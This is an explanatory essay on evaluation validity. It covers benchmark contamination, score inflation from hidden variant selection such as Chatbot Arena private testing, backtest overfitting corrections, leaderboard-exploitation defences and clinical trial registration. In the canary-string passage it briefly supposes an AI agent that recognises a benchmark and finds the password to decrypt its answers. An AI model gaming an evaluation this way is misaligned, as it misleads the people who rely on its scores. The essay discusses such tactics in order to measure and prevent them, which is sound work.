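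GPQA, a collection of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, is meant entirely for testing, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels a dataset's only part "train" by default. The developers' software selected data by label, so it put paraphrases and German machine translations of the test questions into the training data.

While Soofi S trained on this material, its score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise didn't look suspicious, because it was gradual, with no jump when the contaminated data came in, and the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period. Without a copy of the model trained on clean data, nobody can tell how much of the 11-point GPQA rise came from contamination.

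Outsiders found the GPQA questions in the published training data shortly after the model's release. The developers then checked the rest of the data and found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, for which they had not reported results. They withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison, and released a corrected dataset. Their software now accepts only data on an approved list, and they screen the final training data for n-grams from the tests.

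The approved list deals with the actual mistake. The n-gram screen would probably have missed many of the paraphrases and nearly all the translations. Outsiders could not have found the problem if the developers had kept their training data private, as most leading companies do.

### A margin after the training cutoff

Evaluators can't remove anything from a finished model, but they can choose test questions that appeared well after its training cutoff. They need this margin because they often don't know exactly when the training data end. The margin resembles an embargo but serves a different purpose. In López de Prado's scheme, the analyst knows exactly when the training data end, so data that end before the test need no embargo.

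*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested how well stated cutoffs match what models know. The researchers asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the average score dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average dropped in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff. The model's own answer for its cutoff was September 2021.

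Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. The researchers suggest that the two dates may reflect different stages of training. Refusals make the drops harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events may contain more information about them than its answers show.

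Part of the explanation is how developers collect text. *Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) estimated cutoffs from how well models predicted text from different dates. According to Pęzik and colleagues' summary, it found that new copies of the web contain a lot of outdated material, and that developers' software often fails to remove duplicates of old pages. A training set collected in 2023 may therefore hold much more text from earlier years. People also keep writing about an event for months, so training sets usually contain little about the last weeks before a cutoff.

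A drop in a model's scores before its stated cutoff is harmless to an evaluator who wants clean questions, since it means the training covered less recent material than the developer states. The danger is training data from after the stated cutoff, and a low average score can't rule that out. Pęzik and colleagues looked for the earliest likely end of the training data, but a contamination check needs the latest possible end.

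A benchmark can also use the wrong cutoff date. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, lists model cutoffs, some of them inferred from release dates and earlier models. For Claude models, it uses the reliable knowledge cutoff, which can be months earlier than the end of the training data.

Zhang and Stadie left a margin of 30 days in their experiment with clean questions. That may be too short for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge of financial facts became sparse only in June 2026, after a stated cutoff of 30 April. Paleka and colleagues suggest either allowing a few months or waiting until the model's release, since its weights can't contain anything that happened later. Three months after the latest date the developer gives would be defensible for most models, though this judgement rests on very few cases. For a model such as Qwen3.5, whose developer states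 only a year, the release date is safer.

The release date is a firm limit only if the developer doesn't update the model under the same name and neither its standing instructions nor a web search supplies later facts. A wider margin also leaves fewer fresh questions, which are already scarce. In forecasting, the remaining questions are further in time from the training data, so the recency effect lowers the score even without leakage.

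### Keeping the questions secret

An embargo in finance doesn't require secrecy, because the analyst controls the training data and can leave out the prices in the test block even though they are public. Benchmark makers don't control what developers train on, so some of them keep the test secret.

The strictest approach is a private test set, where the benchmark's makers keep the questions secret, run the models themselves and publish only the scores. This keeps the questions off the web, but if the model runs on its developer's computers, the questions have to be sent there. The developer may promise not to store them, but outsiders have to trust that promise. Outsiders also can't check the questions for mistakes.

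A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in every file of a public test. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on text that included the code. But the method depends on developers running the search, and it fails when someone reposts a question without the code. The paraphrases in the training data of Soofi S would probably have lacked the code too.

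Benchmark makers can also publish the answers in encrypted form, with a password for people who want to run the test. A program that copies web pages then collects only meaningless characters. This helps prevent the answers from being collected by accident, but anyone can post the decrypted answers. An agent that recognises the test and has web access might also find the password and decrypt them.

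If a developer trains on the public half of a benchmark, the private half can also become easier without being leaked. Training Olmo 3 on rewritten MuSR questions raised its score as much on questions left out of the training as on those included.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how benchmarks become saturated, meaning that they can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. They examined 60 benchmarks and calculated an index for each:

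$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and *SE* is the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much that difference could vary by chance. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 when they are far apart.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the two models score 90% and 88%. The standard error of the gap would normally be about 0.4 percentage points, so a 2-point gap would be well beyond chance. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if the benchmark had only 100 questions, the square root of the true number. The standard error is then 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which they class as high saturation. When they used the true number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks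 stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Larger test sets tended to be less saturated and older ones more saturated, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. They conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation.

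That advice is reasonable, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four had been saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the study could have detected only a very large difference between private and public benchmarks.

Saturation is also a poor measure of contamination. Models that master a task will all score near the top, whether or not they have seen the questions. Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated if one developer has trained on the questions and its rivals haven't. The study therefore offers weak evidence that private benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models about as quickly as public ones. It offers no evidence about whether private benchmarks keep answers out of training data.

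A better test of secrecy would be to write a large set of questions, publish a randomly chosen half, and keep the rest private. The halves would be about equally difficult, so a model that later did better on the published half would probably have gained from exposure to it. The comparison would still miss any gain that carried over to the private half.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The newer benchmark has longer and more realistic programming tasks from public and private repositories. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

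OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on two reviews, that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Both reviews covered the 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five experienced software engineers judged each task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set) and the second found 249 (34.1%). The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

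Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions didn't mention. Some instructions were misleading or left out requirements. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. The flaws therefore bias scores in both directions.

A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Tests that checked too little could account for about 69 of those passes. That leaves at least 36 tasks where the model succeeded despite overly strict tests or bad instructions. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, reproduced them from its training data, or found them in later commits if its copy of the repository still contained them. OpenAI didn't report a contamination check like the one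 it ran on SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear which of these happened.

Models certainly got better at programming during those eight months, but we can't tell from the 57-point rise how much better. Purging, margins and secrecy would not have fixed the faulty tests, and outside reviewers could not have examined those tests if all the tasks had been private. OpenAI has retracted its recommendation and hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Models would have no existing fixes to remember for these new tasks, at least until someone publishes the solutions.

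## Can a benchmark score be corrected for the number of attempts behind it?

New tasks with no published answers would stop models from passing by memory, but developers could still make many attempts. A developer who runs 27 versions of a model on these tasks and publishes only the highest score will probably report too high a score, because the winning version was partly lucky. Finance researchers have calculated how much luck to expect from a given number of attempts, and they require a better backtest result to account for it.

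### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose an analyst backtests *N* trading rules that have no skill at all, so that each one's true Sharpe ratio is zero. By chance, some of the measured ratios will be above zero and some below. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximate formula for how high the best one will be on average, measured in standard errors:

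$$E_N \approx 0.423\,Q\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\,Q\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)$$

A quantity that follows the standard bell curve falls below *Q*(*p*) with probability *p*, and *e* is about 2.718. The weight 0.577 is a rounded mathematical constant, and 0.423 is 1 minus it. For ten rules, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57.

When the true ratio is zero, an annual Sharpe ratio measured over *y* years has a standard error of about 1/√*y*. The analyst can therefore expect these ratios from the best of her worthless rules:

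| Rules tried | One year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

The best result expected from luck alone is only about twice as high after a thousand attempts as after ten. But it keeps rising with more attempts, so, as Bailey and López de Prado (2021) point out in *Finance Is Not Excused*, no Sharpe ratio is high enough to be convincing if the number of attempts could be anything. They add that the common practice of halving a backtest's Sharpe ratio has no scientific basis.

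Bailey and colleagues also use the formula to calculate a minimum backtest length of (*E<sub>N</sub>*/*S*)² years for a target Sharpe ratio *S*. An analyst who has tried 45 independent rules needs at least five years of data before a ratio of 1 is informative, and one who has tried 1,000 needs almost eleven. At exactly the minimum length, the best of *N* worthless rules reaches the target about half the time. The minimum is therefore useful for rejecting short backtests, but a backtest that meets it can easily be a fluke.

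### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built a significance test on the same idea:

$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(R-R_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{D}\right), \qquad D = \sqrt{1 - gR + \tfrac{1}{4}(k-1)R^2}, \qquad R_0 = E_N\sqrt{V}$$

*R* is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, such as a day or a month. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the threshold, the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of *N* worthless strategies. It equals *E<sub>N</sub>* times √*V*, where *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the attempts. *T* is the number of returns. The same lead over the threshold counts for more when *T* is larger.

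The denominator, *D*, adjusts for returns that don't follow the bell curve. Skewness, *g*, is negative for a strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally suffers a large loss. Kurtosis, *k*, is 3 for the bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, so the same lead over the bar gives a smaller result. Φ converts that result into the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below it, and analysts usually look for at least 0.95.

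This number is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the bar would have had a lower measured Sharpe ratio than this strategy did. Bailey and López de Prado describe it as the probability that the strategy's true average return is positive, but that probability also depends on how rare good strategies are, which the calculation leaves out.

*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) tested 2,304 versions of a strategy. Many were nearly identical, so the researchers grouped similar versions together and counted nine independent attempts. Over 179 months, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.09 a month, slightly below the bar of 0.11, which is the ratio expected from the best of nine worthless strategies. The difference of −0.02, multiplied by the square root of 178, is −0.27. The denominator is close to 1 for such a small ratio,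 so the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.40. If the researchers had counted all 2,304 versions as independent and used the same *V*, the bar would have been about 0.25.

The result also depends heavily on *V*. Bailey and López de Prado state that a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of daily returns drops below the 95% standard after only three independent attempts. That requires the attempts to differ by more than chance. If they differ only by chance, the formula gives 99% after three attempts and takes nine to drop below 95%. Analysts should therefore report both *N* and *V* so that readers can check the bar.

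Researchers who use AI to look for trading strategies can make many attempts quickly. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials by the time it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of data. That many trials put the bar at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 a year, and none of the strategies came close. Counting every logged trial was strict, since most of them measured things other than trading profits. But even ten trials would have put the bar above 2 a year, because there were so few days of data.

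Software can at least make the count of attempts reliable, whereas an analyst working by hand might forget a failed test or decide that it didn't count. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents write trading strategies and can test them only through one program, which records every attempt.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and their colleagues propose a different check, which estimates how often the strategy that looks best on one part of the data ranks in the bottom half on the rest. An analyst could divide her record into six blocks, pick the best strategy on three of them, and see where it ranks on the other three. She would repeat this for each of the 20 ways to choose the three blocks. If the winner lands in the bottom half in 12 of them, the estimated probability of overfitting is 60%. The check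 requires the returns of every strategy, not only the winner. It measures how good the selection is rather than how good the strategies are, so the probability would be about 50% for 27 equally excellent strategies, the same as for 27 worthless ones.

### Backtests and later results

If hidden selection is common, strategies should do much worse after their designers have finished choosing them. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues tested this in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), using 888 strategies written on Quantopian, a website for building and testing trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after it was finished. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later ones.

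Results over only six months are so noisy that even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted them poorly. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies whose authors had run more backtests. This is stronger evidence of selection, because noise in the later results wouldn't produce that pattern.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) had longer records for 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients, with backtests averaging 10.7 years and live records averaging 4.6. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use, according to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio, according to the abstract reproduced by Alpha Architect (2018).

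Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) adds that only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. The median loss was still 62% when the researchers compared only the three years before and after each launch, so the financial crisis doesn't explain the decline. The most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more than the simplest, which is consistent with selection because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust.

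The sample may even make the banks' strategies look better than they were. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that strategies the banks later withdrew had lost 90% of their Sharpe ratios after going live. Bailey and López de Prado cite a study that found a similar pattern in American exchange-traded funds launched between 1993 and 2014. The funds' underlying strategies had beaten the market by about 5% a year in backtests but roughly matched it afterwards.

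Hidden selection isn't the only cause of these drops. Some of the backtests probably contained lookahead bias, and a real pattern can fade once other investors start trading on it. A bank may also launch a strategy just after the strategy has done unusually well. An analyst therefore can't use the 73% to correct her own backtest, but a drop that large is a reason for concern when the number of attempts is undisclosed.

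### Twenty-seven variants of a language model

The formula for *E<sub>N</sub>* works for benchmark scores too, because they also vary by chance. If a model can solve a proportion *p* of all tasks of some kind, and a benchmark contains *n* of those tasks, the standard error of the model's score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 500 tasks and a true accuracy of 80%, this is 1.8 percentage points.

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The best of the 27 should score about 2.0 standard errors too high. On 500 tasks that is 3.6 points, for a published score of about 83.6%. On a benchmark of 30 questions, the standard error is 7.3 points, and the same calculation gives an excess of nearly 15 points. The true figure is closer to 13, because the bell curve is a rough approximation for so few questions and no variant can score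 above 100%.

In practice, variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so they also have the same luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model this by dividing the chance error in each variant's score into a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. If the correlation between any two variants' scores is ρ (rho), the variant's own part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors. Choosing the highest score favours variants whose own luck was good, but it can't do anything about luck they all share. The expected inflation is therefore

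$$\text{inflation} = E_N \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times \text{standard error}$$

For the 27 variants, this gives:

| Correlation between variants | 500 tasks | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 points | 15 points |
| 0.46 | 2.6 points | 11 points |
| 0.71 | 1.9 points | 8 points |
| 0.92 | 1.0 points | 4 points |

Yang and Chen found a median correlation of 0.71 across 12 families of related models. The 0.46 and 0.92 both come from the same five variants of a small Qwen model. The researchers averaged the variants' results on two benchmarks: GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, and MMLU, with 14,042 exam questions. GSM8K has far fewer questions, so its score is noisier and accounts for 91% of the luck in the average. The variants also disagreed more on GSM8K, and the resulting correlation was 0.46.

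That calculation treats every question as a separate random draw. When Yang and Chen instead drew MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, as if a new version of the exam might cover different subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. A developer who knows exactly how many variants it tried could therefore still justify one correction more than twice as large as another.

The examples assume that the variants are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, it will usually win on merit and its score will be only slightly inflated. Releasing the best of 27 variants is sensible, but reporting the score used to choose it is a problem. The developer can avoid this by running the winner on new questions and reporting that score instead.

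### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The company behind it, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings that AI developers often cite. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let some developers test several unreleased models at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 over the same period. Cohere, a smaller company, tested four. Meta's total was 43 including variants on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

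Singh and colleagues argue that developers who can test many variants and withdraw the ones that do badly end up with inflated ratings. LMArena replied that it had designed its policy to prevent this, by publishing a rating only for the model that the developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison found that reply disappointing. A company can still submit dozens of models and let the public see only the winner's rating.

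In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes the claim that private testing can raise a rating by more than 100 points, because the numbers in the plot behind that claim did not come from Chatbot Arena. It also puts the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, not the 8.8% the researchers counted. The Decoder reports that LMArena denies that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage.

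LMArena is probably right that luck alone wouldn't add 100 points. If each variant's rating had a standard error of 8 points, for example, the best of 27 equally good variants would look about 16 points too high. Visitors ask each variant different questions, so the variants' errors would be less correlated than on an ordinary benchmark, and correlation wouldn't reduce this figure much. The inflation disappears if LMArena calculates the published rating only from votes cast after the developer chose the winner, but not if it includes the votes used to make that choice.

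But a developer with 27 tries also learns which style of answer visitors prefer. A correction for luck doesn't remove the resulting gain in rating, because that gain would appear again in a fresh vote. Whether it counts as an unfair advantage depends on what the rating is supposed to measure.

### How many attempts could a lead survive?

Nobody outside a company usually knows how many variants it tried, so outsiders can't calculate a deflated score. Yang and Chen instead calculate the largest number of hidden attempts that a published lead could survive. Rosenthal used the same approach for medical and psychological research in 1979, when he asked how many unpublished negative studies it would take to overturn a published result.

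The correction starts with *z*, one model's lead over another divided by the standard error of that lead. Without a correction for selection, *z* must exceed 1.64 to meet the usual 5% standard. The required value rises with the number of hidden variants and falls as the correlation between them increases. If the developer tried 27, a correction that assumes nothing about the correlation requires a *z* of about 2.9. In a typical comparison, 27 correlated variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

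Outsiders don't know the correlation between variants either, so the result is a curve. For instance, the curve might show that a lead holds up against 17 hidden variants if every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.56. The calculation uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because even one variant that differs from the others gives the developer another real chance at a lucky score.

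Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. Using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions, they compared each model with the one ranked just below it. The median *z* for the 394 leads was 0.17, and 391 of them did not reach even 1.64. Those 391 leads needed no correction, because ordinary chance could already explain them.

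That result is less damning than it sounds, because when a leaderboard has 395 models in a limited range of scores, most neighbours will be nearly tied, and the ranking can still distinguish a model in tenth place from one in two-hundredth. But companies often advertise that their model has just overtaken the previous leader, which is a comparison between neighbours.

The correction for hidden attempts matters for the few leads that pass the ordinary test. The top model on the leaderboard had a *z* of 2.61. For its lead to pass after a correction for 27 hidden variants, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allow for uncertainty in the other inputs. They found the lowest pairwise correlation in each of 12 families, and the highest of these was 0.79. The third-placed model, with a *z* of 1.81, no longer passes if the developer tried as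 few as three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model had a *z* of 3.01 and passed under every correction they tried.

None of this is evidence that these developers did hidden testing. Yang and Chen borrowed the number 27 from Chatbot Arena, a different leaderboard. Their method also assumes that the developer chose all its variants before seeing any scores. The guarantee doesn't cover a developer who looks at the results, trains a new variant to do better and tests again.

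### Correcting the winner's score

Picking the top model on a leaderboard is also a form of selection, even when every entrant makes a single attempt. The model in first place likely had good luck with the questions, so its score is probably too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

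They estimate the inflation with a bootstrap, a method that treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks a benchmark might have contained. For SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models on those tasks.
3. Take the winner of this draw and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.
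4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller set of tasks produces more luck than the full one.

If the winners scored 1.23 points higher on their draws than on the full benchmark, the adjustment would be 0.90 points. Using fewer than 500 tasks in each draw matters when models are nearly tied, because a full-size bootstrap would treat the small gaps between them as real when they may be luck. The method also keeps all the models' results on each task together, so it accounts for correlation between them without a separate estimate.

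In February 2026, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that these two scores were inflated by 0.90 points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3% for both. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points.

The order at the top was also uncertain. In the random draws, the top three models came first 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues grouped models whose plausible ranks overlapped, which put 13 of the 173 in the top tier. With a stricter standard of evidence, the tier grew to as many as 29.

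Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest adjustment was for a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of the 81 models shared the top tier. Halving the inflation takes about four times as much data, as does halving the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio.

To check the method, the researchers split each benchmark in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Without a correction, the winners' scores dropped by an average of 2.38 points on the second half. The correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers knew the true accuracies, it cut the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error in any one winner's score only dropped from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction doesn't remove the ordinary uncertainty of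 a 500-task test.

The 0.90 points also cover only the selection visible on the leaderboard. If each of the 173 teams had privately tried several versions and submitted the best, the scores would have been inflated before the ranking began. The bootstrap can't detect this because its data don't include the discarded versions.

### Years of reusing the same test

Before language models, many researchers expected repeated testing to distort scores much more than it apparently did. By 2019, they had been testing image-recognition programs on the same two sets of images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for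 ImageNet.

The drop in scores didn't follow the pattern expected from years of selection. If researchers had been fitting their programs to the old test images, the newest programs should have gained little on the new images. Instead, the order of the programs hardly changed, and each improvement on the old images went with a slightly larger improvement on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were somewhat harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later attributed most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the new images.

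Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found something similar in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors there can submit many entries and see their scores from one test on a public leaderboard, but a second test, used only once, decides the final ranking. In most competitions, scores on the two tests were close, with little sign that competitors had fitted their entries to the first test.

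According to the formula for inflation, repeated testing should inflate ImageNet scores only slightly, for two reasons. First, the standard test has 50,000 images, so a program with an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of only 0.19 points. Even the best of 10,000 equally good and independent programs would score just 0.75 points too high. Second, the programs weren't independent, which makes the effective number of attempts smaller. Mania and colleagues (2019) found that image-recognition programs agree about individual images far more often than their accuracies alone would suggest.

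Researchers also weren't trying to exploit the test, and someone who is can do much better than by picking the best of many attempts. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 54%. If she instead reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets, she will score about 60%, although she knows nothing about the subject. This works because each score reveals a little about the correct answers, and taking the majority combines that information.

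Computer scientists designed two defences against this kind of feedback. The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues (2015), puts a program between the analyst and the test data. When she asks for a score, the program compares her result on her own training data with that on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so she learns almost nothing new about the test data. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the test result with random noise added. The program can return only a limited number of these noisy results before the test data are used up, but it can answer a very large number of questions for which the two results are close.

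The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt (2015), is simpler. A leaderboard that uses it shows a competitor a new score only if that score beats her previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats her previous best. In the example with random answers, nearly all 100 submissions would get the same score, so the competitor couldn't tell which sets to reverse. She also couldn't see real improvements smaller than the margin.

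Both methods need an organiser who keeps the answers secret and controls every test. They would suit a private benchmark, but developers run most public benchmarks on their own computers as often as they like, and no leaderboard software can limit what they learn from those runs.

The studies from 2019 are only partly reassuring about today's leaderboards. Related language models make similar mistakes, which limits score inflation as it did for image recognition. But a benchmark with 500 tasks has ten times the standard error of one with 50,000 images, so the same 10,000 attempts would inflate a score of 75% by about 7.5 points instead of 0.75. Many language model benchmarks also have no equivalent of Kaggle's final test. And an AI agent can read its score, change its approach and try again many more times than a human competitor would.

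### Contamination

The image programs of 2019 had mostly learned from fixed sets of training images that were separate from the test. Language models often lack this separation. A correction for the number of attempts assumes that scores vary by chance around the model's true ability, but contamination raises all of them.

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 10% of a benchmark's questions and can solve 70% of the others. It will score 73%, which is 3 points too high. If the developer tested it only once, there is no selection to correct for, and the deflated score is still 73%.

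Contamination can even make the correction smaller. Variants trained from the same contaminated model tend to reproduce the same memorized answers, which makes their scores more correlated. Yang and Chen's method would then treat the variants as near copies and correct for fewer independent attempts, even though all their scores are inflated.

Contamination can also raise a score much more than selection does. The Hubble models gained 21 points from 16 copies of the test questions, nearly six times the 3.6 points gained by choosing the best of 27 independent variants on a 500-task benchmark. Xu and colleagues list contamination among the biases their method does not correct. Their adjusted score of 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified therefore still includes whatever the leading models gained from memorizing published fixes. At least 82 of that benchmark's 500 tasks are also defective.

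## What do preregistration and prospective testing add?

Correcting for hidden attempts requires knowing how many attempts were made, which developers rarely publish, and it leaves memorised answers in the score. With preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis, measure and analysis before they see the data, so they can't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. A prospective test rules out memorised answers because the forecaster records each prediction before the outcome exists. A study can have either feature without the other. A preregistered test on old questions can still be contaminated, and a company that enters 27 models in a live forecasting contest can still advertise only the best one.

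### Trial registration

A large heart trial measures many things, including deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the thickness of artery walls. By the usual statistical standard, a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one of them. With ten independent measures, it has a 22% chance of appearing beneficial on at least one. Researchers are therefore supposed to choose in advance the one measure by which they will judge the drug, called the primary outcome.

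A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, and registration later became a general condition of publication, according to *Registering Study Analysis Plans (SAPs) Before Dissecting Your Data*. An entry gives the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after this change. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

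| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials with a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. The best evidence that registration contributed to the fall comes from the trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as their main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome.

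But none of the earlier trials was registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the counts equally well. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, so the later drugs didn't face stiffer competition from other drugs. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would normally make favorable results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left a new treatment less to add, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out either explanation, and they declined to call the link between registration and the results causal.

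Kaplan and Irvin also required only that a trial be registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000. Some teams may therefore have registered their primary outcome years into the trial, though if the trial was blinded, they would not have known which patients were taking the drug.

Cancer research doesn't show the same pattern. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug at least as often as unregistered ones, after allowing for sample size, blinding and industry funding. One possible reason is that companies registered trials early when they expected them to go well. Many researchers also still register late. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* found that 59% of trials were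 registered in advance.

Registration probably reduces researchers' freedom to choose a favorable outcome, but we should not expect a drop from 57% to 8% wherever it becomes compulsory.

### Silent trials and reporting rules

Medical researchers test prediction models prospectively in silent trials. The software runs the model on patients' data in real time and stores the predictions without showing them to doctors, so the predictions can't affect care. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. The evaluation of Epic's updated sepsis model also used scores that the software had produced in real time.

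Kwong and colleagues (2022), at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, described a silent trial of a model that uses ultrasound scans to predict which infants have a blocked kidney. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the hospital had changed the format of its images. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUROC rose to 0.85–0.91 on two further sets of patients. A backtest on the original scans would not have revealed the new image format.

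A silent trial can't show whether patients do better when doctors see the predictions. Showing that requires a trial in which some doctors or patients get the model and others don't. Two sets of reporting rules make bad trials much harder to hide, though they can't prevent them. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies in live care. Researchers following it describe how people used the system, any safety problems, and any changes to the software during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they tested, how they handled poor or missing input, how staff were meant to use the output, and what errors the algorithm made.

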